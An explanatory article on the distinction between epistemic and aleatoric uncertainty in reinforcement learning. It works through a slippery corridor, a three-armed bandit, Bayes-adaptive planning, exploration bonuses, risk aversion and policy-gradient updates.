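# Uncertainty about the best policy and randomness in the environment in reinforcement learning

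## Unknown environments, random outcomes and random actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, takes actions in an environment, such as a video game or a warehouse, and receives numbers that score the results. Over time it learns to collect more of this reward. An agent may be unable to predict what will happen because it does not know how its environment works. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and it shrinks as the agent gathers data. Outcomes may also vary from one attempt to the next even when the agent knows all the probabilities and the best way to act. This randomness is called aleatoric uncertainty.

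"Epistemic" comes from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, and "aleatoric" from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice. The words once distinguished two senses of "probability", which can mean a degree of belief or a statistical frequency, as Daston (2007) explains in *The History of Emergences*. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) traces their later use in work on modelling in the 1990s and then in machine learning.

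### A corridor with a slippery floor

Most of the theory describes an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP specifies the states the environment can be in, the actions available to the agent, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the rewards. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier states or actions. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, for each state.

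*Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Murphy (2024), uses a corridor of three squares as an early example. A goal lies below the bottom square and a dead end above the top one. Entering either ends the episode, which is one run from start to end. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, and nothing else gives any reward. The agent has two actions, up and down. In Murphy's version every move succeeds. In the variant used here, each move has a one in ten chance of going the opposite way, and the agent starts on the middle square.

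The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, so here it is either 1 or 0. (Many authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so that the agent prefers to collect them soon; the corridor needs none.) Since the return varies from episode to episode, the standard aim is to maximise its average, the expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $r_t$ the reward at step $t$. For the policy "always down" the sum is short. After two moves the agent has slipped neither time, with probability 0.81, and reached the goal; or it has slipped both times, with probability 0.01, and hit the dead end; or it has slipped once and stands on the middle square again, where everything starts afresh. The expected return is therefore 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 81/82, or about 0.988. No policy does better. An agent that knows the corridor has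 nothing left to learn about it, and about one episode in 82 will still end at the dead end.

"Always down" is a deterministic policy because it always gives the same action in the same state. A stochastic policy draws its action at random. If the agent chooses down with probability 0.8 and up with probability 0.2, it moves down only 74% of the time, and its expected return falls to 0.89. Choosing at random has no advantage here or in any other finite MDP. Murphy notes that every finite MDP has at least one optimal deterministic policy.

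### Probabilities over environments

Now suppose the agent has never used these controls. It thinks it equally likely that the wiring is normal and that it is crossed, in which case "up" moves the agent down and "down" moves it up, with the same one-in-ten slips. These are two different MDPs, with opposite best policies. The agent can learn which one it is in by Bayes' rule, which turns the probabilities it held before seeing some data (the prior) into the ones it should hold afterwards (the posterior):

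$$P(M \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid M)\,P(M)}{\sum_{M'} P(D \mid M')\,P(M')}.$$

Here $M$ is a possible environment and $D$ is the data. The updated probability of each environment is its prior probability times the probability of the data in that environment, rescaled so that the updated probabilities add up to one. Suppose the agent presses "down" and moves down, which has probability 0.9 with normal wiring and 0.1 with crossed wiring. The agent's probability for normal wiring then rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the same thing happens again, it rises to 81/82.

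The fraction 81/82 has now appeared with two meanings. The expected return of 81/82 describes the floor, and no amount of data will change it. The probability of normal wiring is also 81/82, but it depends on what the agent has seen so far. One more press of "down" will change it to 729/730 if the agent moves down, or back to 0.9 if it moves up.

Real problems have more than two candidate environments, and the agent usually has to learn the probabilities. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, illustrates this with a biased coin whose chance of heads, $p$, someone tries to learn by flipping it. If every value of $p$ is equally likely at first, then after 7 heads in 10 flips the belief about $p$ centres on 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.13. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, it centres on 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.014. The next flip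 is hardly easier to predict, and its standard deviation stays near 0.46. The uncertainty about $p$ is epistemic, which O'Donoghue says is also called parametric, Bayesian or model uncertainty, while the randomness of the flips is aleatoric.

The Bayesian approach needs a prior, and the agent's conclusions depend on it. An agent that began 99% sure of crossed wiring would, after the same two downward moves, still give normal wiring a probability of only 0.45, though a third such move would raise it to 0.88. In *Decision-making under uncertainty*, Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) consider a car whose mass lies somewhere between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. With no information about which masses are likelier, they argue, there is no logical basis for assigning them probabilities. They prefer to keep a whole set of possible MDPs and look for the policy with the best worst-case performance across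 the set. Their concern is fair when data are scarce, but a prior makes it possible to calculate the probability that a given policy is the best one, which a set of possible MDPs alone does not.

### The agent's own dice

*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three sources of unpredictability, using the example of an agent built to play whatever arcade game someone connects it to. Epistemic uncertainty arises because the agent's designer does not know in advance which game that will be or how it behaves. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the game, such as the shape of each new piece in Tetris, which is random however well the agent knows the rules. Algorithmic uncertainty comes from random numbers the agent itself may use, for instance to try an unusual move now and then.

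An older comparison between roulette and horse racing illustrates the difference between random outcomes and an unknown environment. Anyone can establish a roulette wheel's odds by spinning it often enough, while the odds on a horse race express somebody's judgement. The line between the two depends on the chosen model, since a gambler who could measure the ball's speed would assign the wheel different odds. Within a given MDP the line is sharp, because uncertainty that remains when the MDP's probabilities are known is aleatoric, and uncertainty about which MDP is the true one is epistemic.

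### Three arms

The cleanest setting for all this is a bandit, an environment with a single state in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several actions. The name comes from the slot machine, and the actions are its "arms". Take one with three:

- The *safe arm* always pays 0.6.
- The *coin arm* pays 1 or 0 by a fair coin, tossed afresh at every pull.
- The *sealed arm* pays the same at every pull, either always 1 or always 0, and the agent gives each case probability one half.

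The agent knows these descriptions, so the only thing it does not know about its environment is which kind of sealed arm it has.

On the first pull, the coin arm and the sealed arm each pay 1 or 0 with equal probability, so both have an expected payoff of 0.5. An agent that forecast only its next reward could not tell them apart. Over two pulls, the coin arm gives the sequences 1-1, 1-0, 0-1 and 0-0 with probability one quarter each, while the sealed arm gives only 1-1 or 0-0, with probability one half each.

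After one pull, the agent knows what the sealed arm always pays. If it pays 1, Bayes' rule reduces the probability of the environment in which it always pays 0 to zero, because that environment could not have produced the result. Pulling the coin arm doesn't change the agent's beliefs, because it already knew the coin was fair.

Lu and colleagues measure ignorance of the environment by the environment's entropy, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no answers needed to identify it. For the three arms, the entropy is one bit, and a single pull of the sealed arm supplies that bit. A hundred pulls of the coin arm produce a record that takes a hundred bits to write down, but none of those bits carries information about the environment. The surprise of an outcome is therefore a poor measure of how much the agent learns from it.

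### Unsure of the value, unsure of the policy

An agent can be uncertain about its environment and still know the best policy. Suppose a bandit has only two arms, the safe arm and one whose average payoff is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3. The agent knows the second arm is worse than the safe one, even if it has no idea where in that range the payoff falls. If there were a thousand equally likely values, the agent would lack about ten bits of information about the environment and none about the best policy. The same can happen in the corridor. If the wiring is normal but the slip rate could be either one in ten or three in ten, the expected return of "always down" is 0.99 or 0.84, and "always down" is the best policy either way. But if the agent doesn't know whether the wiring is crossed, it is also uncertain about the best policy, because the wiring determines which button it should press.

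An agent can also know the average payoffs almost exactly and still be unsure which arm is best. Suppose the only alternative to the safe arm has an average payoff between 0.599 and 0.601, with every value in the range equally likely. If it has a 50% chance of being better than the safe arm, uncertainty about the best policy is as large as it can be. This uncertainty hardly matters, because the wrong choice lowers the average payoff by at most 0.001 per pull.

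So a probability that some policy is best and a probability that some arm pays well are different quantities, and the three arms pull them apart. The coin arm pays 1 half the time, but the probability that "always pull the coin arm" is the best policy is zero, because its average of 0.5 is below 0.6 in every environment the agent considers possible. For "always pull the sealed arm" that probability is one half, and the remaining half belongs to the safe arm. (These are probabilities about which policy is best in the true environment. What an agent should do while it does not yet know the answer is a further question.)

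Lu and colleagues point out that identifying a complex environment completely can take an enormous or even infinite number of bits, most of which may have no bearing on reward. In their example, a large share of the situations in an environment carry heavy penalties, so the agent should avoid them and doesn't need to learn in detail how they work. They propose that a designer pick a *learning target*, such as a good policy, that takes a modest amount of information to learn and loses little reward compared with the best possible behaviour.

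### What random actions do and do not express

The probabilities in a stochastic policy are easy to mistake for degrees of confidence. One common rule, Boltzmann exploration, gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with its estimated reward:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\exp(\hat{R}(a)/\tau)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\hat{R}(a')/\tau)},$$

where $\hat{R}(a)$ is the estimate for action $a$ and the temperature $\tau$ sets how evenly the choices spread. In Murphy's illustration, with a temperature of 1, estimates of 4 and 6 lead to probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88. It would be natural to read this as 88% confidence in the second action. But the formula has no place for the amount of data behind the estimates, and it returns 0.88 whether they rest on two trials or two million. A simpler rule, ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimate except for a fixed fraction of the time, when it picks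 at random. With a fraction of one tenth and two actions it gives 0.05 and 0.95 for estimates of 4 and 6, and exactly the same for 4.9 and 5.1.

An agent may also choose at random even when it knows the environment's rules. If it knows that two arms each yield 0.6, any mixture of them is optimal, and an even split shows only that the choice makes no difference. Randomness can also help when part of the state is hidden. Badings and colleagues describe an agent that sees the same colour in two situations that call for opposite actions. Without memory to tell the situations apart, the agent could get stuck if it always chose the same action, but it eventually reaches its target if it chooses at random. Conversely, an agent that always pulls the safe arm doesn't act randomly, but it learns nothing about the sealed arm.

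Sometimes, though, random actions do reflect what the agent does not know. Lu and colleagues describe an agent that trains several estimates of its action values on randomly perturbed versions of the same data, so the estimates differ where the data leave the values uncertain. From time to time, the agent picks one estimate at random and acts on it for a while. The algorithm generates the randomness in this choice, but the differences among the estimates represent the agent's remaining uncertainty.

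The two sorts of randomness can look the same on a single turn. Suppose one agent guesses at random whether the sealed arm pays, with probabilities given by its beliefs, and pulls the sealed arm if it guesses yes and the safe arm otherwise. Another agent flips a fair coin to choose between the arms. On the first turn, each pulls the sealed arm with probability 1/2. Once each has pulled it and received 1, the first agent pulls it every time, while the second keeps flipping its coin.

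## Why the difference changes what an agent should do

An agent that has one pull and wants the highest average reward takes the safe arm, because 0.6 is more than the average of 0.5 from either of the other arms. The source of the uncertainty doesn't affect this choice. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves more generally that an agent that acts only once and cares only about its average reward needs only the probability of each hidden state, given what it has observed. For both of the other arms, those probabilities are one half and one half, whatever the source of the uncertainty.

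### Ten pulls

Over ten pulls, the safe arm yields 6 and the coin arm yields 5 on average. The agent can also pull the sealed arm once and then take whichever option is better. Half the time the sealed arm yields 1, and the agent stays with it for a total of 10. Otherwise the first pull yields 0, and the agent takes the safe arm nine times for a total of 5.4. The average is 7.7. Over $n$ pulls, this plan yields $0.8n - 0.3$ on average, compared with $0.6n$ for the safe arm, so it is better when there are at least two pulls.

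| Pulls | Safe arm throughout | Coin arm throughout | Sealed arm once, then the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 79.7 |

The agent should resolve its uncertainty about the sealed arm as early as possible, even if that means giving up some reward, because each pull of delay loses 0.2 reward on average.

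Decision theorists define the value of information as the average reward of choosing with the information minus the average reward of choosing without it. An agent that knows what the sealed arm gives averages 0.8 a pull, because there is an even chance that the arm gives 1, and otherwise the agent takes 0.6 from the safe arm. That is 0.2 more than the safe arm gives, or 1.8 over the nine pulls after the trial. The trial gives up 0.1 on average, because the sealed arm averages 0.5 and the safe arm gives 0.6. The net gain is 1.7, the difference between the totals of 7.7 and 6. Ten thousand tosses of the coin would not change any later choice, so their value is zero.

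Wang, Lizotte and colleagues (2005), in *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization*, describe a rule from 1999 that builds on this idea. For any action $a$ other than the one that currently looks best, $a_1$, it computes the value of perfect information,

$$\mathrm{VPI}(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(Q(a) - \bar{Q}(a_1),\; 0\big)\big],$$

where $Q(a)$ is the action's true value, which the agent does not know, and $\bar{Q}$ is an average over its beliefs. Learning more about $a$ helps only if $a$ turns out to beat the present favourite. The agent then picks the action with the highest $\bar{Q}(a) + \mathrm{VPI}(a)$. If the values are payoffs per pull, the sealed arm scores 0.5 + 0.2, the safe arm 0.6 and the coin arm 0.5, so the agent tries the sealed arm. Unfortunately it would do the same with one pull left, when it can no longer use what it learns. The rule never looks further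 than one step ahead, which the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives as its main limitation.

Most real cases mix the two uncertainties, and randomness in the outcomes makes the agent give up more reward to learn which arm is better. Suppose the sealed arm hides a coin that pays 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and the two are equally likely. If one pull revealed the bias, the agent could average 7.25 over ten pulls. But a good arm sometimes pays 0 and a bad one sometimes pays 1, so one pull can mislead the agent. If it tries the arm once, stays if it paid and otherwise switches arms, it averages 6.89.

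### Beliefs as part of the state

To compare such plans in general, an agent has to foresee how its beliefs will change. The standard device is the *Bayes-adaptive MDP*, whose states are pairs: the agent's situation in the environment, $s$, and its current probabilities over environments, $b$. Each action moves both. The agent does not know which environment it is in, but it does know how Bayes' rule will shift $b$ after each possible result. The enlarged problem therefore has known probabilities and, as Guez, Silver and Dayan explain in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012), the agent can in principle solve it like any other MDP. With $n$ steps left, the value of a state is

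$$V_n(s,b) = \max_a \sum_{s',r} P_b(s',r \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r + V_{n-1}(s',b')\,\big],$$

$$P_b(s',r \mid s,a) = \sum_M b(M)\,P_M(s',r \mid s,a).$$

This Bellman equation defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that may follow. $P_b$ is the agent's forecast, an average over the environments it considers possible, and $b'$ is its belief after seeing the reward $r$ and the next situation $s'$. With no steps left, the value is zero.

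For the three arms, $b$ is just the probability that the sealed arm pays. An agent that starts from one half compares three numbers:

- safe arm: $0.6 + V_{n-1}(\tfrac12)$
- coin arm: $0.5 + V_{n-1}(\tfrac12)$
- sealed arm: $\tfrac12\,[\,1 + V_{n-1}(1)\,] + \tfrac12\,[\,0 + V_{n-1}(0)\,]$

Pulling the coin doesn't change the agent's belief, so the coin's expected reward is always 0.1 below the safe arm's. Pulling the sealed arm changes the agent's belief to 1 or 0. If the agent pulls the sealed arm with two pulls left, the second pull is worth 1 or 0.6, an average of 0.8, compared with 0.6 if its belief were still one half. The planner includes this gain of 0.2 without any instruction to explore.

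A *Bayes-optimal* agent, one that solves the equation exactly, still gets less reward on average than an agent that already knows its environment. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing driver who has to drive and brake a few times to find out how slippery a track is, and loses time in the first run. An agent that knew the sealed arm's payoff from the start would average 8 over ten pulls instead of 7.7.

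The Bellman equation does not label uncertainty as epistemic or aleatoric. The forecast $P_b$ gives one half for both the coin and the sealed arm, which differ only in the next belief $b'$. On this argument, an ideal agent needs no separate label. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that the agent values reducing uncertainty only for the reward it may bring later. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) adds that solving a Bayes-adaptive MDP does not by itself split uncertainty into two parts.

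Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, go further and call the usual way of discussing the two kinds incoherent, because researchers use each word for several different quantities. They would start from a decision and a loss, which measures how bad each action is in each possible world. Uncertainty is then the loss the agent expects from its best action, and the reducible part is the amount by which it expects new data to lower that loss. If the loss is how far the chosen arm's average falls short of the best arm's, the safe arm has an expected loss of 0.2 on the next pull, since the agent misses 0.4 if the sealed arm pays. One look into the sealed arm would bring this to zero, but no number of coin tosses would lower it. Using squared error as the loss gives variance as the measure of uncertainty, and using the logarithmic score for probability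 forecasts gives entropy.

The argument holds only for an agent that carries its whole belief forward and plans with it.

### When exact planning is out of reach

Hardly any agent can carry out the exact calculation. A hundred pulls on ten arms with unknown chances of success can produce about $5 \times 10^{21}$ different tallies of successes and failures, each with its own belief. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012) also observe, in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, that an agent that keeps learning may never return to the same belief, so it cannot reuse earlier calculations. Bandits with independent arms are an exception. Duff and Barto note in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* that an agent can find the optimal strategy there with fairly little computation by using Gittins indices, which are scores it computes for each arm separately.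 They call the problem intractable for MDPs in general.

One solution is to plan with sampled environments. The planner of Guez and colleagues draws an environment from the agent's beliefs, simulates one future in it, and repeats this many times with new draws. The environment stays fixed throughout each simulated future, so a sealed arm that gave a reward of 1 gives 1 again. The simulated results therefore reflect what the first pull revealed, and the planner never has to apply Bayes' rule inside the search. With enough simulations, its choices approach the Bayes-optimal ones. On a maze task, it collected 965 points, compared with 818 for a method based on the value of perfect information. More recent systems such as *VariBASed* (2026) train neural networks to approximate both the belief and the planning.

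Planning takes less computation if the agent plans in the average environment and treats its belief as frozen. In the average environment the sealed arm is a fair coin, so the agent always chooses the safe arm and collects 6 instead of 7.7. Freezing the belief removes the only part of the Bellman equation that distinguished the two kinds of uncertainty, so the agent has to restore the distinction some other way.

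Agents are usually encouraged to explore with a bonus for uncertain actions, and their behavior depends on which kind of uncertainty the bonus measures. If the bonus is the standard deviation of the payoff, it is 0.5 for both the coin and the sealed arm, which raises each score to 1. If the agent then opens the sealed arm and finds it empty, it will pull the coin at every later turn, because the coin's bonus never shrinks. If the bonus instead measures only the spread in the agent's beliefs about the average payoff, the coin gets no bonus, and the sealed arm gets 0.5 until the agent has tried it once.

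Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, object that adding a bonus to a reward estimate makes little sense when the estimate is itself unreliable. They use a weighted average instead:

$$r^{\text{EUBRL}} = (1 - P_U)\,\bar{r} + P_U\,\mathcal{E}, \qquad P_U = \mathcal{E} / \mathcal{E}_{\max}.$$

$\bar{r}$ is the estimated reward of an action in a state, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the epistemic uncertainty about the action's rewards and consequences, multiplied by a scaling factor $\eta$. The largest value $\mathcal{E}$ can take is $\mathcal{E}_{\max}$. At full ignorance $P_U$ is 1, and the agent chooses actions by their uncertainty alone. As data accumulate, the weight shifts to the estimate. With $\eta = 2$ the sealed arm scores 1 at first, and after one pull its score equals its reward. With $\eta = 1$ it scores 0.5, and the agent never pulls it. The designer therefore has to decide through $\eta$ whether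 exploring is worthwhile, whereas in the Bellman equation this depends on the number of remaining pulls.

Ma and Lee prove that, for a broad class of priors and long enough runs, the agent's total shortfall from the best policy is close to the smallest that any algorithm can guarantee. They also tested the method on small exploration problems. In Chain, a five-state corridor where actions sometimes slip, it averaged 3,473 points over 1,000 steps. Two other methods with added bonuses reached 3,465 and 3,462, which is within the noise, and planning in the average environment without a bonus reached 3,078. In Loop, a deterministic task with two circular routes, the method scored 395 and planning in the average environment scored 233. In DeepSea, the agent must choose a move with a small penalty at every step to reach a distant reward. One setting of the method solved the noisy version in every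 run at every size. None of the methods used for comparison rewarded total uncertainty, so these results are better evidence for encouraging exploration than for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. All the tasks were small enough for exact tables of states, and Ma and Lee leave extending the method to neural networks as an open problem.

The method fails on a constructed two-armed bandit with a prior that is both wrong and confident. The measured epistemic uncertainty is low from the start, and the agent will probably commit to the worse arm for good. Exact planning does not remove this danger. With ten pulls, trying the sealed arm is worthwhile only if the agent gives it a probability of more than about 0.13 of paying. An agent that starts at 0.1 will never try it, so it will never find out that it was mistaken.

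### A fixed policy in new surroundings

So far the agent has learned while it acted. Often a designer trains a policy on a limited set of examples, say 200 levels of a video game, and then runs it on levels it has never met. Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, analyse what ignorance does to such a policy. During training the screen shows everything the agent needs. On a new level it sees the screen just as clearly, but several different environments fit its training data, and it cannot see which of them it is in. The problem has become a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which part of the state is hidden. Ghosh and colleagues call it the *epistemic POMDP*. Each episode starts with a draw of one environment $M$ from the posterior given the training data $D$, and the agent plays the whole episode in $M$. A policy's score is

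$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big],$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is its expected return in environment $M$. If the true environment came from the prior, this score equals the policy's expected return at test time.

As in the Bayes-adaptive MDP, the hidden variable is which environment the agent is in. An agent with memory could narrow this down as it plays, but many trained policies react only to the current screen. The best such policy may be random, even though each candidate environment on its own has a deterministic optimal policy.

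Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game. The agent sees an image $x$ and names its label. A correct guess ends the episode, while a wrong one costs 1 and the agent guesses again. With one guess it should simply name the likeliest label. With repeated guesses and a memory it should work down the list from the likeliest label to the least likely. Without a memory, a policy that names label $y$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ makes $1/\pi(y \mid x) - 1$ wrong guesses on average when $y$ is the true label. To minimise the average over labels, one minimises $\sum_y p(y \mid x, D)/\pi(y \mid x)$ while keeping the probabilities $\pi$ at a total of one, and the solution is

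$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\sqrt{p(y \mid x, D)}}{\sum_{y'} \sqrt{p(y' \mid x, D)}}.$$

Suppose an agent must keep guessing until it names the right label, and it gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The best memoryless policy, $\pi^*$, guesses them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 and makes 0.6 wrong guesses on average. Guessing in proportion to belief averages 1 wrong guess. An agent that always guesses the likelier label is wrong forever in one case out of ten, which averages 2 wrong guesses if the game stops after 20. An agent with a memory averages 0.1, because it switches labels after a wrong guess. $\pi^*$ is random because the agent doesn't know the label, and an agent that was sure of it would always guess it. But the probabilities in $\pi^*$ differ from the agent's beliefs.

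When an agent doesn't know which environment it is in, its best policy can be one that isn't best in any of the possible environments. For example, an agent can stay, for a reward of 0, or press one of two switches. In environment A, the first switch gives a reward of 1 and the second gives −2. In environment B, these rewards are swapped. If the two environments are equally likely, each switch averages −0.5, so a memoryless agent should stay, although staying is certainly not the best policy for the true environment. Similarly, in the three-arm example, the safe arm would still be the right choice for a single pull if the coin arm were replaced by one that gives 1 exactly when the sealed arm gives 0. The probability that a policy is best therefore doesn't determine whether the agent should follow it. A policy with a 99% chance of being best is still a poor choice if it gains 1 when it is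 best and loses 200 otherwise.

Training policies to act more randomly can fail, as Ghosh and colleagues show with a branching maze. The agent goes left or right at each of $n$ junctions, and the goal lies at either the far left or the far right end. The best memoryless policy flips a coin at the first junction and then keeps going in the same direction, so it succeeds half the time. With ten junctions, a policy that flips a coin at every one succeeds only once in 1,024 attempts, because randomness helps only where the agent doesn't know which way to go. Their method, LEEP, trains four policies on different samples of the training levels and pulls each towards a combined policy, which acts randomly mostly where the four disagree.

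### Risk, advice and old data

An agent may also care about more than its average reward. Over ten pulls, always pulling the coin arm and always pulling the sealed arm both average 5, but the totals have standard deviations of 1.6 and 5. Lucky and unlucky coin tosses partly cancel, but if the sealed arm is empty, it is empty on all ten pulls. To account for caution, Simeone uses the value-at-risk, the largest total reward the agent will reach or exceed with a chosen probability. At 90%, it is 3 for the coin arm, 0 for the sealed arm, 6 for the safe arm and 5.4 for the plan that tries the sealed arm once. An agent that ranks plans this way will stay with the safe arm, giving up 1.7 on average to avoid a possible loss of 0.6.

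Some researchers make the agent cautious only about its ignorance of the environment. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, average over random outcomes as usual but apply a risk measure to the posterior over environments. The coin then keeps its value of 0.5, and the sealed arm's value falls. They prove that such an agent tends to underestimate a policy's true value, and that this underestimate grows with caution and shrinks with more data. But an agent too cautious to try something collects no data about it. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) relates this problem to the quantile of the posterior that the agent uses. The sealed arm is worth 0 at a low quantile and 1 at a high one, so the same formula can lead the agent to avoid the arm or try it. The two extremes are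 the worst-case planning that Badings and colleagues prefer and planning for the best environment in the set. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) works out which risk measures are compatible with step-by-step planning by Bellman-style recursion and which require other methods.

When an agent can ask for help, the distinction matters even for a single pull. Simeone includes abstaining and passing the decision to a person among the possible actions. Someone who has looked inside the sealed arm can raise the agent's average reward on one pull from 0.6 to 0.8. Over ten pulls, the advice adds only 0.3 to the average total, because the agent can learn what the arm pays by trying it once. Advice can't help the agent with a fair coin, because nobody can predict how it will land.

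A new measurement would help with the coin, such as a sensor that reads each toss before the agent chooses. Randomness is therefore "irreducible" only for an agent with a given set of sensors. For prediction, *JUCAL* (2026) recommends collecting more labelled examples if epistemic uncertainty dominates and measuring more variables for each example if aleatoric uncertainty dominates. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) applies the same rule after a system has declined to make a prediction.

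Ignorance is most dangerous in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset. Training then tends to favour actions whose value the agent has overestimated, because the agent cannot try them and correct the error. The common remedy is pessimism, a penalty that grows with the disagreement among several learned models of the environment. The penalty must not also grow with the environment's randomness. If thousands of records show that a coin pays 70% of the time, it is a better choice than the safe arm, but subtracting its standard deviation of 0.46 would wrongly rule it out.

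Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, argue that pessimism also keeps agents from using what their models have correctly inferred beyond the data. They instead draw models from a posterior while keeping the policy close to a reference policy, and report better results than pessimistic methods on standard benchmarks. Their posterior is unusual because it weights each model by its agreement with the agent's current value estimates rather than by the probability it gives to the recorded data. They also draw a new model at every step of an imagined episode, whereas the Bayes-optimal objective keeps one model throughout. For a memoryless policy on the three arms, the average is the same either way. But redrawing makes the sealed arm act like a coin flipped at every step, so a policy that can remember no longer gains the 1.7 available from opening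 it.

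## What a policy gradient's action probabilities represent

Many widely used reinforcement-learning methods run a stochastic policy, observe the return, and adjust the policy so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. They never list the possible environments or assign them probabilities. The action probabilities usually drift towards 0 or 1 during training, but the update rule shows that this drift is not a reliable measure of the agent's growing confidence.

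### From expected return to update rule

The policy depends on adjustable numbers $\theta$, its parameters, which may be the weights of a neural network. Write $\tau$ for everything that happens in one episode and $R(\tau)$ for its return. The probability of an episode is a product of the agent's choices and the environment's responses:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t).$$

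The expected return is $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$, and training changes $\theta$ along the gradient of $J$, the direction in which it rises fastest. The return of a given episode does not depend on $\theta$, only its probability does. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ for any positive $p$,

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau).$$

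The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they do not contain $\theta$. This leaves

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The agent can estimate this average from a single episode. It multiplies the return by the sum of the gradients $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, which statisticians call scores. It then moves $\theta$ a small step in the resulting direction, scaled by a constant $\eta$, the learning rate. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, trace this estimator, known as REINFORCE, to a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams.

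The agent needs no model of the environment, because the transition probabilities have cancelled. But the environment still affects the gradient, because the expectation averages over both the agent's random choices and the environment's random responses. A single episode doesn't separate the two. Suppose the agent is on the bottom square of the slippery corridor, presses "up", and slips down into the goal. The return is 1, so the update makes "up" more likely on that square. Over many episodes "down" does better and the average update favours it, but the agent never identifies this success as a slip. After the update it can discard the episode and keep only the new value of $\theta$.

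### Two arms and one reward

In a bandit, the policy can have one parameter per arm and turn the parameters into probabilities with the formula of Boltzmann exploration, so that $\pi(a) \propto e^{\theta(a)}$. This is the softmax policy. Unlike in Boltzmann exploration, the parameters are not estimates of reward. If they start at zero, they always add up to zero, whatever the arms pay. When the agent pulls arm $a$ and receives $r$, the update is

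$$\theta(a) \leftarrow \theta(a) + \eta\,(1-\pi(a))\,r, \qquad \theta(b) \leftarrow \theta(b) - \eta\,\pi(b)\,r \ \text{ for every other arm } b.$$

Take two arms with mean rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, and let $p$ be the probability of pulling arm 1. The agent pulls arm 1 with probability $p$, which raises $\theta(1)$ by $\eta(1-p)r_1$ on average. Otherwise it pulls arm 2, which lowers $\theta(1)$ by $\eta\,p\,r_2$ on average. The expected change is

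$$\eta\,\big[p\,(1-p)\,r_1 - (1-p)\,p\,r_2\big] = \eta\,p\,(1-p)\,(r_1 - r_2),$$

the learning rate times the product of the two action probabilities and the difference in mean reward. With the safe arm and the coin arm, $p = 0.5$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the safe arm's parameter rises by 0.0025 per pull on average. At $p = 0.99$ it rises by only 0.0001. Steps shrink as the policy approaches either extreme, including the wrong one, and the amount of evidence so far plays no part in their size.

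Suppose the agent now chooses between the safe arm and one other, with equal probabilities and a learning rate of 1. It pulls the other arm and receives 1. That arm's parameter rises to 0.5, the safe arm's falls to −0.5, and the probability of pulling the other arm again becomes 0.73. The calculation is the same whether the other arm is the coin arm or the sealed arm, even though after this reward the sealed arm is certain to be the better choice and the coin arm is still certain to be the worse one.

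If pulling the sealed arm gives a reward of 0, the policy-gradient update is zero and the parameters don't change. An agent using Bayes' rule would then assign probability 1 to the sealed arm being empty and never pull it again, while the policy-gradient agent still pulls it next time with probability one half. That probability falls only gradually, as the agent collects rewards from the safe arm.

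The order of the rewards matters too. Suppose the agent chooses between the sealed arm and the coin arm, and each has paid 1 once. The agent's probability of pulling the sealed arm is now 0.61 if it pulled the coin arm first and 0.39 if it pulled the sealed arm first. By Bayes' rule, the sealed arm is certainly better in either case. Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?* that the probabilities depend on the whole sequence of past rewards, so no summary such as each arm's average and number of pulls can reproduce them. Thompson sampling, by contrast, uses a posterior for each arm.

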